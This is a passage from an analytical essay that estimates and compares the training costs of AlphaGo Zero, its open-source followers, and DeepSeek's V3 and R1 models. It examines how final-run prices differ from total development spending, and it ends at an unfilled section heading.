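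Silver and colleagues describe two runs, each starting from random parameters.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, in blocks of layers | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master is a stronger version from early 2017.

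"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports that 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers updated the network's parameters. It does not give the number of machines that played the training games, although that work took nearly all of the computing. The single machine with four TPUs (chips that Google designed for neural networks) that it mentions is the one AlphaGo Zero used in its matches. At 0.4 seconds per move, one such machine could have played only about 3,000 games in the three days of training, and would have needed 13 years to play all 4.9 million. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute, seems to have confused this machine with the training hardware when he praised DeepMind for training the system on four TPUs.

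### Dan Huang's estimate

The best-known cost estimate comes from Dan Huang's blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which calculates the unreported number of machines from the number of games. The calculation uses Silver and colleagues' figure of about 0.4 seconds per move and Huang's assumption of 211 moves per game.

1. Playing 4.9 million games of 211 moves at 0.4 seconds per move takes about 414 million seconds.
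2. The run lasted 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, so about 1,595 machines must have been playing at once.
3. With four TPUs in each machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs.
4. Google was charging $6.50 per TPU-hour in March 2018, so 72 hours cost $2,986,822.

For the 40-day run, Huang kept the same assumptions but doubled the time per move to 0.8 seconds, because the network had twice as many layers. Playing 29 million games then takes about 5.4 million TPU-hours, which cost $35,354,222.

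Huang left out the GPUs that updated the network, which make little difference to the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, 64 GPUs cost about $9,000 for three days and $123,000 for 40. A larger omission is the games that tested the network during training. After every 1,000 batches, the new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. These tests belong to the final run because they determined which version generated the training data. They add 280,000 games (about 6%) to the three-day run and 1.24 million (about 4%) to the 40-day run.

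### Testing the inputs

The assumed length of the games has little effect on the total. Another blog analysis, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), assumed 250 moves per game instead of 211, which raises the total by 18%.

The number of TPUs per game matters much more. Dan Huang assumed that each training game used four TPUs, as the match machine did. The other analysis assumed one, which gave a total of about 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run. According to that analysis, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind, confirmed this number. That confirmation is secondhand, but Dan Huang's assumption is unconfirmed.

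The $6.50 hourly price may also be wrong for the chips DeepMind used. Google charged that for a Cloud TPU, a board with four second-generation chips. If the TPUs in the paper were single chips, $6.50 would have rented four of them for an hour instead of one. DeepMind probably used first-generation TPUs for AlphaGo Zero, since it used them to generate games for its successor, AlphaZero. Google never rented those out, so they have no market price and any rental figure is a substitute.

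| Assumption | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs per game, $6.50 for each TPU (Dan Huang) | $3.0 million | $35.4 million |
| Four TPUs per game, $6.50 for all four | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| One TPU per game, $6.50 for each TPU | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| One TPU per game, $6.50 for four | $0.19 million | $2.2 million |

Epoch AI warned that its 2023 cost estimates for the final training runs of 124 systems could be several times too high or too low. For AlphaGo Zero, two ambiguities about what counts as a TPU produce a 16-fold range of estimates.

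An estimate based on the number of operations avoids both ambiguities, and the paper describes the network precisely enough to count them. Almost every layer applies 256 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 area of 256 channels, at all 361 points of the board, which takes about 426 million operations. The smaller network has 38 such layers and takes 16 billion operations to evaluate one position, while the larger has 78 and takes 33 billion. With 1,600 simulations per move and 211 moves per game, the three-day run took about 2.7 × 10²² operations and the 40-day run about 3.3 × 10²³.

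That work would have cost $0.3 million for the three-day run and $4 million for the 40-day run on V100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2018, assuming 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Searching a game tree may use chips less efficiently than ordinary training, and at 15% utilization the costs rise to $0.8 million and $10 million. The middle two rows of the table fall within these ranges, so Huang's figures are probably several times too high as rental prices.

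The same count of operations gives some evidence on the number of TPUs per game but doesn't settle it. Making 1,600 evaluations in 0.4 seconds requires 65 trillion operations per second. A first-generation TPU could do at most 92 trillion, so one chip would have had to run at about 70% utilization, which is high but possible. Four chips could have done the work easily.

Doubling the time per move for the larger network is reasonable, since it does twice as much arithmetic. The doubling also implies that the 40-day run used about 1,400 machines, close to the 1,595 for the three-day run, as one would expect if DeepMind used the same cluster for both. Without it, the number would be about 700. But the larger run also used a transposition table, which stores positions so that the program can recognize them when a different order of moves leads to them. If the table saved many evaluations, the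 time per move would have less than doubled. In the extreme case where it stayed at 0.4 seconds, Huang's estimate would fall from $35.4 million to $17.7 million.

Google itself did not pay any of these prices. Huang acknowledges that the rental rate probably includes a healthy profit margin. At the usual two-to-one ratio of rental to amortized cost, the 40-day run would have cost Google roughly $18 million on Huang's assumptions and $2 million to $5 million on the V100 estimate. An outsider using the same training method today would pay about $520,000 for the 40-day run, assuming H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

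### The $25 million figure

Some people also say that AlphaGo Zero's hardware cost $25 million, usually citing a news article by Elizabeth Gibney published on *Nature*'s website on October 18, 2017. The figure doesn't come from the paper by Silver and colleagues, which gives no hardware price.

The $25 million figure makes no sense as the price of the four-TPU match machine, which would have to be rented out around the clock for 110 years to bring in that much, even at $6.50 an hour for each TPU. It is more believable as the purchase price of the hardware that played the training games, since it works out at about $12,500 per TPU for 2,000 TPUs or $3,900 per TPU for 6,380. It would then be capital expenditure, not the cost of a run.

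The $25 million figure has also been applied to the wrong program, AlphaZero. In a chess.com discussion titled *Stockfish vs. Alpha-Zero hardware discrepancy*, the user SillyPants71 said they had read that AlphaZero used $25 million worth of hardware in its match against the chess program Stockfish. Another user replied that AlphaZero had used four TPUs.

### What came before the final runs

Huang estimates that replicating the 40-day experiment would cost someone outside Google $35 million. This covers only the final run, so it leaves out the cost of every earlier version of AlphaGo. Huang says that salaries would be extra.

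| Version | Best-known result | Hardware in matches | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Published October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Elo is a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should win about 75% of their games.

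AlphaGo Zero's network learned Go without seeing any human games, so DeepMind (2017) could fairly describe the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the program's designers had learned a great deal from earlier versions. AlphaGo Lee had already trained part of its network on games that AlphaGo played against itself, and the team repeated that process several times. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm. AlphaGo Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by learning from human games and kept some hand-designed features. So by January 2017, DeepMind had most of AlphaGo Zero's method working in a program that no human could beat.

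*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind also repeatedly tuned the settings that control the search during play. At first, the team tried values for one setting at a time. Testing a single value took 1,000 games of about 20 minutes each, which used 400 GPUs for 6.7 hours. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

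The team then switched to Bayesian optimization, in which software fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how often AlphaGo would win with untested settings, and chooses the next combination to try. The model can cope with noisy results, so 50 games per combination were enough. Chen and colleagues say the method could find a good combination within a few hundred steps. At the same rate of play, each step took about 134 GPU-hours, so 300 steps would take about 40,000 GPU-hours, or $80,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

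Tuning cost little compared with the final runs but produced large gains. In two rounds of development before the Lee Sedol match, it raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. DeepMind also tuned the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games, and four of them gained between 129 and 300 Elo points each. After each round, the team gave the results to the developers of the next version.

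Earlier versions of AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly with rollouts, in which a simple program quickly plays a game through to the end. During development, the tuning software gave more and more weight to the network, which eventually led the team to drop rollouts from AlphaGo Zero. The final design does not show that DeepMind paid for several rounds of tuning to find out that rollouts were unnecessary.

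AlphaGo Zero also had development runs. The team chose the search settings for the three-day run using a network from a preliminary run, whose length and cost the paper doesn't give. It tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The team also trained four networks on games from a previous run to compare the new design with AlphaGo Lee's. Two changes, a deeper type of network and a single network in place of two, each added about 600 Elo points. This comparison probably cost little because it reused existing games, and generating games was the main expense.

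### The team and the calendar

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists 17 authors, 10 of whom were also among the 20 on the first AlphaGo paper. One of the new authors was Fan Hui, who had helped design the tests after losing to AlphaGo in 2015.

The authors' working hours aren't public, but their pay has a rough upper limit. DeepMind submitted the paper in April 2017, 18 months after the match against Fan Hui. If all 17 authors had worked full-time for those 18 months at $330,000 a year, the median package that Cottier and colleagues estimated for more recent models, they would have cost $8.4 million. That is a small addition to Huang's price for the 40-day run but almost three times his price for the three-day run. On the V100 estimate, staff could have cost as much as the 40-day run. The calculation omits engineers and managers whom the paper doesn't list.

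The three-day run took about half a percent of those 18 months, and the 40-day run took 7%. AlphaGo Lee alone trained for several months. The whole project took longer than 18 months, because AlphaGo Fan already existed when that period began. Four of the researchers who wrote the first AlphaGo paper had presented a neural network for choosing Go moves at a conference in 2015, and one of them, David Silver, wrote his 2009 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and search in computer Go.

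DeepMind hasn't published enough to calculate a development multiplier for AlphaGo Zero, but rough limits are possible. If the 40-day run is the final run, the three-day run counts as development because DeepMind used its network to help choose the settings. Counting only that development run, Huang's figures give a lower limit of 1.08. For an upper limit, suppose DeepMind never had more computing for Go than the cluster that Huang's method implies for the 40-day run. Keeping that cluster busy for the whole 18 months would have used about 14 times as much computing as the run. The true multiplier is almost certainly well below 14, since AlphaGo was not the only use for Google's chips, but it could easily be 2 or more. AlphaGo Master's training would bring it to at least 2 if it used as much computing as the 40-day run.

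The multiplier also depends on which run is treated as the final one. If the question is when a program first learned superhuman Go without human games, the three-day run is the right starting point. A preliminary run of the same size would then bring the multiplier to 2, before any of AlphaGo Master's training is added. How much of the training of Master and the earlier versions to attribute to AlphaGo Zero depends on the allocation rule.

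AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, benefited from this work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero used the same hyperparameters that DeepMind had found for AlphaGo Zero by Bayesian optimization. An estimate of AlphaZero's final run therefore omits that earlier search. Reusing the results may have saved a lot of training. In *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), de Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu studied an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hive and found that trying every configuration could easily take tens of years of training.

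### What followers spent

DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo Zero's code or trained network, so outsiders couldn't simply pay for a rerun. The *AlphaGo Zero* analysis notes that the paper omits a constant that controls how widely the program searches, and that many of the other settings depend on one another. Developers who wanted a similar program had to work out such missing details themselves.

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open-source replication, reached superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, later built KataGo, which also started from random play and used no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final model with about a fiftieth of the computing.

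| Program | Hardware and time | GPU-years | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s for 13–14 days | 74 | $1.3 million |
| KataGo, first main run | About 27 V100s for 19 days | 1.4 | $25,000 |
| KataGo, networks available in 2022 | More than 15,000 V100-days | More than 41 | More than $720,000 |

The first two rows give the prices of final runs, which are only part of each follower's cost. The ELF figure is slightly lower than the cost of the full final run, because training continued for about 16 days and Facebook chose a model from shortly before the end. The price for 16 days is $1.5 million.

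ELF OpenGo's network had as many blocks as the network in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which Huang priced at $3.0 million. The two runs may have differed in length and final strength, so comparing them is only a loose check on his estimate.

KataGo saved compute mostly through better training methods. One improvement was to vary how long the program searches before each move. A game of Go produces only one result for the network to learn from, so it helps to play many quick games, but the network learns more about choosing moves from long searches. Wu therefore had KataGo search deeply on a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, and used only the deep searches as training examples. After the first two days, KataGo ran up to 1,000 simulations in each deep search and 200 in each quick one, an average of at most 400 per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

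Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, its wrong prediction about that corner shows where the mistake was, which the final result alone doesn't. KataGo saved further computation by starting with a small network and moving to larger ones as training progressed, as Leela Zero, an earlier open-source program, had done.

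The 50-fold saving is relative to ELF OpenGo. It would be misleading to divide Huang's $35.4 million by KataGo's $25,000 and report a saving of about 1,400 times, because Huang's price is probably too high and the 40-day run trained a network twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's or KataGo's. KataGo's stronger networks also cost much more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training behind the latest ones at more than 15,000 V100-days, at least 29 times as much as the first main run.

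The $25,000 figure understates what it cost Wu to develop KataGo, because it excludes his time and the shorter runs he used to measure what each technique contributed. It also excludes what others had spent on the work he built on, including AlphaZero's learning method and several ideas from earlier Go programs. However, for someone who has KataGo's published code, repeating the run would cost about $25,000, and training a weaker program would cost less. Wu reports that several people have used the code to train programs from random play to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU.

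## DeepSeek-V3: the dispute over $5.6 million

Outsiders had to guess how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, but DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for its V3 model and the price it assumed per GPU-hour. The dispute over V3 was therefore about what the resulting $5.6 million covered. By the end of January 2025, about a month after the release, many people were treating it as the full cost of building the model, and critics replied with figures almost 300 times as large.

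### The bill in the technical report

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for three stages of training. The last column below assumes that each stage used all 2,048 H800s in the cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Price at $2 per GPU-hour | Share | Time |
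|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | | 57 days |

Context extension trained the model to handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company calls the cluster its own, so it probably didn't pay by the hour. The $5.576 million is roughly what a customer would have paid to rent the same GPUs. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek states that it includes "only the official training" and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data".

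The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes some of the work that its $5.576 million figure excludes. DeepSeek had already tested V3's attention mechanism and its type of mixture-of-experts on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. The team also ran ablations on two newer features. One trains the model to predict more than one token ahead, and the other spreads work evenly among the experts (sub-networks that each process some of the tokens). Other experiments compared 8-bit with 16-bit training.

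The $10,000 for post-training is also low because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours covered by that figure can't include training the R1-series model. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 and its predecessor.

The total is believable for a run of this size. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires about 35% of an H800's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so its true utilization was lower. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but neither check is fully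 independent because only DeepSeek knows how many tokens the model was trained on.

### How it became the cost of DeepSeek

Soon after the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, warned in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that nobody should use the price of the last run as the cost of a frontier model. He later added a note saying that he objected mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek itself had stated what the figure excluded.

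On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 made the company famous, but the only training cost in circulation was for V3's final run. People therefore applied that figure to R1, and often to the company as a whole. DeepSeek had never claimed to have spent under $6 million "to develop its artificial intelligence system", which is how Sun and Mackenzie (2025) describe the resulting idea in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*.

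Papers also compare V3's cost with different baselines. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3 with GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to $100 million, or 9 to 18 times as much as V3. GPT-4 finished training more than two years before V3, and the cost of reaching a given ability had fallen considerably in that time.

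In late January, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors worldwide sold technology shares because they feared that DeepSeek's cheaper systems threatened the leading AI companies and Nvidia. The $5.6 million figure can't have been the only reason, since R1 also performed well and DeepSeek's chatbot was suddenly drawing more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini.

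The $5.6 million figure was weak evidence that the industry would need fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If OpenAI had cut the cost of those runs by 90% and changed nothing else, it would have saved less than 9% of its research computing budget. DeepSeek's methods could also have made experiments cheaper, so the potential saving was larger. But companies might well have spent the savings on bigger models, as they had after earlier gains in efficiency.

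Confusing the cost of a final run with total spending can also mislead people in the opposite direction. In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked why Nvidia's projected revenue was so large if frontier models cost only $10 million to $100 million. This is largely because developers also buy chips to run experiments and serve customers.

### What the critics measured

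The largest competing figure came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call the $6 million figure "wrong" as a cost for V3 and compare it to quoting one item on a product's parts list as the price of the whole product. They estimate the cost of the servers available to DeepSeek at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They are also confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

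All three figures are for a stock of hardware. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two used them for research, trading and serving users. As with GPT-4's cluster, most of the cost was for other work.

SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion for servers and DeepSeek's $5.6 million for the V3 run can both be right. The German technology site heise reports in *DeepSeek* that the server figure covers about 60,000 GPUs. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million pays for operating them over that time. The total is then $1.21 per GPU-hour if the chips are always busy. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $3.4 million. If the chips were busy half the time, the run would cost $6.7 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million falls between these two estimates.

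The estimate of that fleet's size is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Patel and colleagues write that they "believe" DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. For more detail, they refer readers to their own model of the chip market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and heise both took their numbers from Patel and colleagues, so neither provides independent confirmation.

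The reported type of chip also changed as people repeated the number. Lambert had cited estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs in "A100 equivalent" and attributed the higher one to SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Amodei said the same in interviews and later corrected himself. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak rate, so "50,000 GPUs" can mean very different amounts of computing power.

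Lambert estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost close to $500 million, and perhaps would have cost more than $1 billion in the United States, though he acknowledged that he knew little about business costs in China. Most of his total was computing, which he thought cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He noted that the V3 paper has 139 technical authors and said their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, but $10 million would be only about $72,000 each. At the $330,000 package used earlier for American researchers, 139 full-time people would cost about $46 million a year.

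A year's operating cost includes R1 and everything else DeepSeek was doing, so it is too broad a measure of V3's cost. More relevantly, Lambert guessed that pretraining experiments for V3 used two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported for the final run. He based this on the common practice of making thousands of small runs before a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a recipe for Tülu 3, a set of fine-tuned models from the Allen Institute.

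Amodei accepted the $6 million for the final run and disputed what people were comparing it with. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should cost three to four times less.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by an amount he equates to a factor of two in training cost.
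3. A model like V3 should therefore cost about eight times less than the American models did.

Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is less than the eightfold reduction he expected. He concludes that V3 was on the trend at best.

His own dates suggest a slightly more favorable conclusion. He describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold per year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, and multiplying by his factor of two gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3's factor of 5.4 is in the middle of that range.

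The result depends on two of Amodei's judgments, the fourfold yearly decline in cost and the size of the quality gap. In 2020, he and his colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone reduced costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. But other estimates support a faster decline by 2024, and Patel and colleagues also cite a fourfold rate. Amodei's argument compares one final run with another, so unlike the replies about hardware and yearly budgets, it doesn't depend on either company's total spending.

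Amodei's other claim, that DeepSeek's spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, is harder to accept. SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek's hardware and operating costs come to about $640 million a year if spread over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024, nearly eight times as much. Rental prices are often about double the cost of ownership, so the gap in computing may be closer to a factor of four.

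In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", because the company seemed to have reported only its final training round. He was right that the figure covered only that round, but DeepSeek had already disclosed this. He gave no estimate of his own. He also said that Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models, though Google didn't talk about it much. Outsiders can't check the efficiency claim without Google's figures.

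Hassabis added that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled some Western models, without saying which. Sun and Mackenzie report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data this way. If it had, V3's full cost would include a share of the cost of OpenAI's models. Lambert points out that the web already contains so much ChatGPT output that a developer can train on it unintentionally, which makes deliberate distillation hard to prove.

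Almost everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Amodei and Hassabis lead competitors of DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote his essay to defend American export controls on chips. SemiAnalysis sells the kind of analysis that its article promotes. Lambert's employer also builds open models, though he praised DeepSeek's methods and said his team was borrowing from them. DeepSeek benefited from looking frugal, and Lambert suggests that a Chinese company facing export controls would naturally want to advertise how much it could do with few chips. These interests are a reason to check the evidence for each figure, and the best-supported one is still DeepSeek's own count of GPU-hours.

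### Between the run and the fleet

The final run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, and DeepSeek's fleet may have cost $1.6 billion. Neither figure is the cost of developing V3, because the first omits the search for a training recipe and the second includes years of other work. If V3 had cost $1.6 billion, its development multiplier would be 287, more than ten times that of the speech model Moshi.

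The multipliers from earlier sections give a sense of what lies between the two.

| Basis | Multiplier | Result for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Range used by Cottier and colleagues | 1.2–4 | $7–22 million |
| Lambert's guess, with the final run added | 3–5 | $17–28 million |
| Olmo 3's GPU-hours | 5.6 | $31 million |
| Company spending divided by final runs | 4.4–10.4 | $25–58 million |

These results show what V3 would have cost in computing if DeepSeek had worked like other developers, not what it actually spent. The last row uses the estimated shares for MiniMax (22.6%) and OpenAI (9.6%), whose budgets also paid for research on future models, so the top of the range is probably too high for one model. Lambert's wording could mean that his factor of two to four already includes the final run, in which case his row would be $11 million to $22 million.

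DeepSeek had already tested much of V3's design on V2, and V3's post-training was tiny, which suggests a multiplier like those of the older language models. But DeepSeek was the first to publish a successful 8-bit training run on a model this large, and its engineers wrote their own software for moving data between chips. Work like that takes a lot of testing, some of it at close to full scale. An analyst who counts a share of V2's cost towards V3 would have to add it separately.

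The number of available GPUs puts a rough ceiling on the compute DeepSeek could have used to develop V3. About seven and a half months passed between the releases of V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. The 2,048-GPU cluster could have supplied 11 million GPU-hours in that time, four times what the final run used. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, as SemiAnalysis believes, they could have supplied about 20 times what the run used. The ceiling could therefore rule out a row of the table only if DeepSeek had no GPUs beyond the 2,048. Some of the work on V3 may also have started before V2 came out, which would raise the ceiling.

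The $25 million to $58 million range excludes staff costs. MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of research computing, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. At those rates, staff would add $8 million to $23 million. DeepSeek reportedly offered some recruits more than $1.3 million a year, so its ratio could have been higher.

### The case for the figure

DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours for each stage of the run, the price it assumed and the costs it excluded. A reader who thinks $2 per GPU-hour is too low can therefore recalculate the cost with another price. At $3, the run would cost $8.4 million. Few commercial developers provide enough information to do this.

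The figure is also comparable with those for other final runs. The table below takes the GPU-hours for V3, gpt-oss and Apertus from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, and those for Llama from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The prices assume $2 per GPU-hour for every kind of GPU, which understates the cost of the models that used newer chips.

| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours | Price at $2 |
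|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 30.84 million H100 | $61.7 million |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss public institutions) | 70 billion | About 6 million H200 | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.788 million H800 | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 5 billion | 2.1 million H100 | $4.2 million |

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful because Meta released that model only five months before V3, and V3 performed as well or better. Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek. Both totals exclude the experiments behind the models, so the difference doesn't come from DeepSeek leaving out work that Meta counted.

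Most of the saving came from V3 using only 37 billion parameters for each token, 11 times fewer than Llama, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed about 11 times less arithmetic. The GPU-hours differed by about the same factor, so DeepSeek and Meta got similar amounts of work out of each GPU-hour. DeepSeek achieved this even though its H800s had slower connections than Meta's H100s and a mixture-of-experts model like V3 has to send more data between chips. It made up for the disadvantage by training in 8 bits and carefully scheduling the data transfers.

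The efficiency gain was real, and anyone who dismissed the $5.6 million figure as propaganda would have missed it. Other developers could also train capable models for a few million dollars, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, released in August 2025. This fits Amodei's view that final training runs were getting cheaper across the industry.

People can still draw too strong a conclusion from a low final-run price. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3's training time to argue that better algorithms could keep improving AI even if advances in computing stopped. That may be true, since developers would still have the chips they already own, but finding better algorithms also takes computing. Lambert argues that V3 would never have existed without plenty of spare capacity for large experiments. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been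 money.

Someone with the complete recipe for V3 would spend close to $5.6 million on computing in total. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and a detailed description of its methods, but it did not release the training data or much of the code. Lambert writes that the figure could be taken at face value if DeepSeek had released those too. He expected other developers to be able to train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million within a few years, as more of the methods became public.

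### R1 for $294,000

R1's training cost became public in September 2025, eight months after the model did. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, reported it in the supplementary material. The long version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks it down, again at $2 per H800-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Price |
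|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an earlier model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. It solved math problems well, but its answers often mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek then trained R1 in alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $294,000 covers R1-Zero as well as R1's own final stages.

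In another respect, the $294,000 covers much less than R1's final run, because it excludes the training of V3's base model, from which both models started. Pretraining and context extension for that model cost $5.57 million at the same rate. Adding the $294,000 gives about $5.86 million, and the reasoning-specific part is 5% of that total. The $294,000 also excludes experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters, which the team ran on A100s before scaling up. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions these experiments but does not give their cost.

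The $294,000 is the right figure for the cost of improving an existing model with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a run that cost about $202,000. That was the cost of the improvement for a company that already had V3's base model and a working method. MiniMax reported a similar cost, $0.53 million, for its M1 model's reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800s. That figure also excludes the base model.

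If accurate, the new figure settled one earlier disagreement. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek was deliberately silent about how much computing R1 took, because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more GPUs than its public account suggested. Amodei had guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The runs DeepSeek disclosed took 512 GPUs and less than two weeks, which is consistent with Amodei's guess, but they don't show how many experiments came first.

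News coverage repeated much of the confusion over V3. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* gave $294,000 as the cost of training the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* mentioned that the base model cost $6 million, but still wrote that the new figure seemed to have demolished Amodei's prediction of $100 billion training runs. The low cost of getting from one model to the next is weak evidence of what the largest future models will cost.

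CTV News compared R1's $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. That comparison makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper. Including the cost of V3's base model lowers the ratio to 17, and the models being compared are still from different years. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for the base model, and noted that the total was still far below the tens of millions that rival models were thought to have cost.

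The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also pointed out that the figure leaves out the base model, and reported that estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The total calculated above is at the low end of that range.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4

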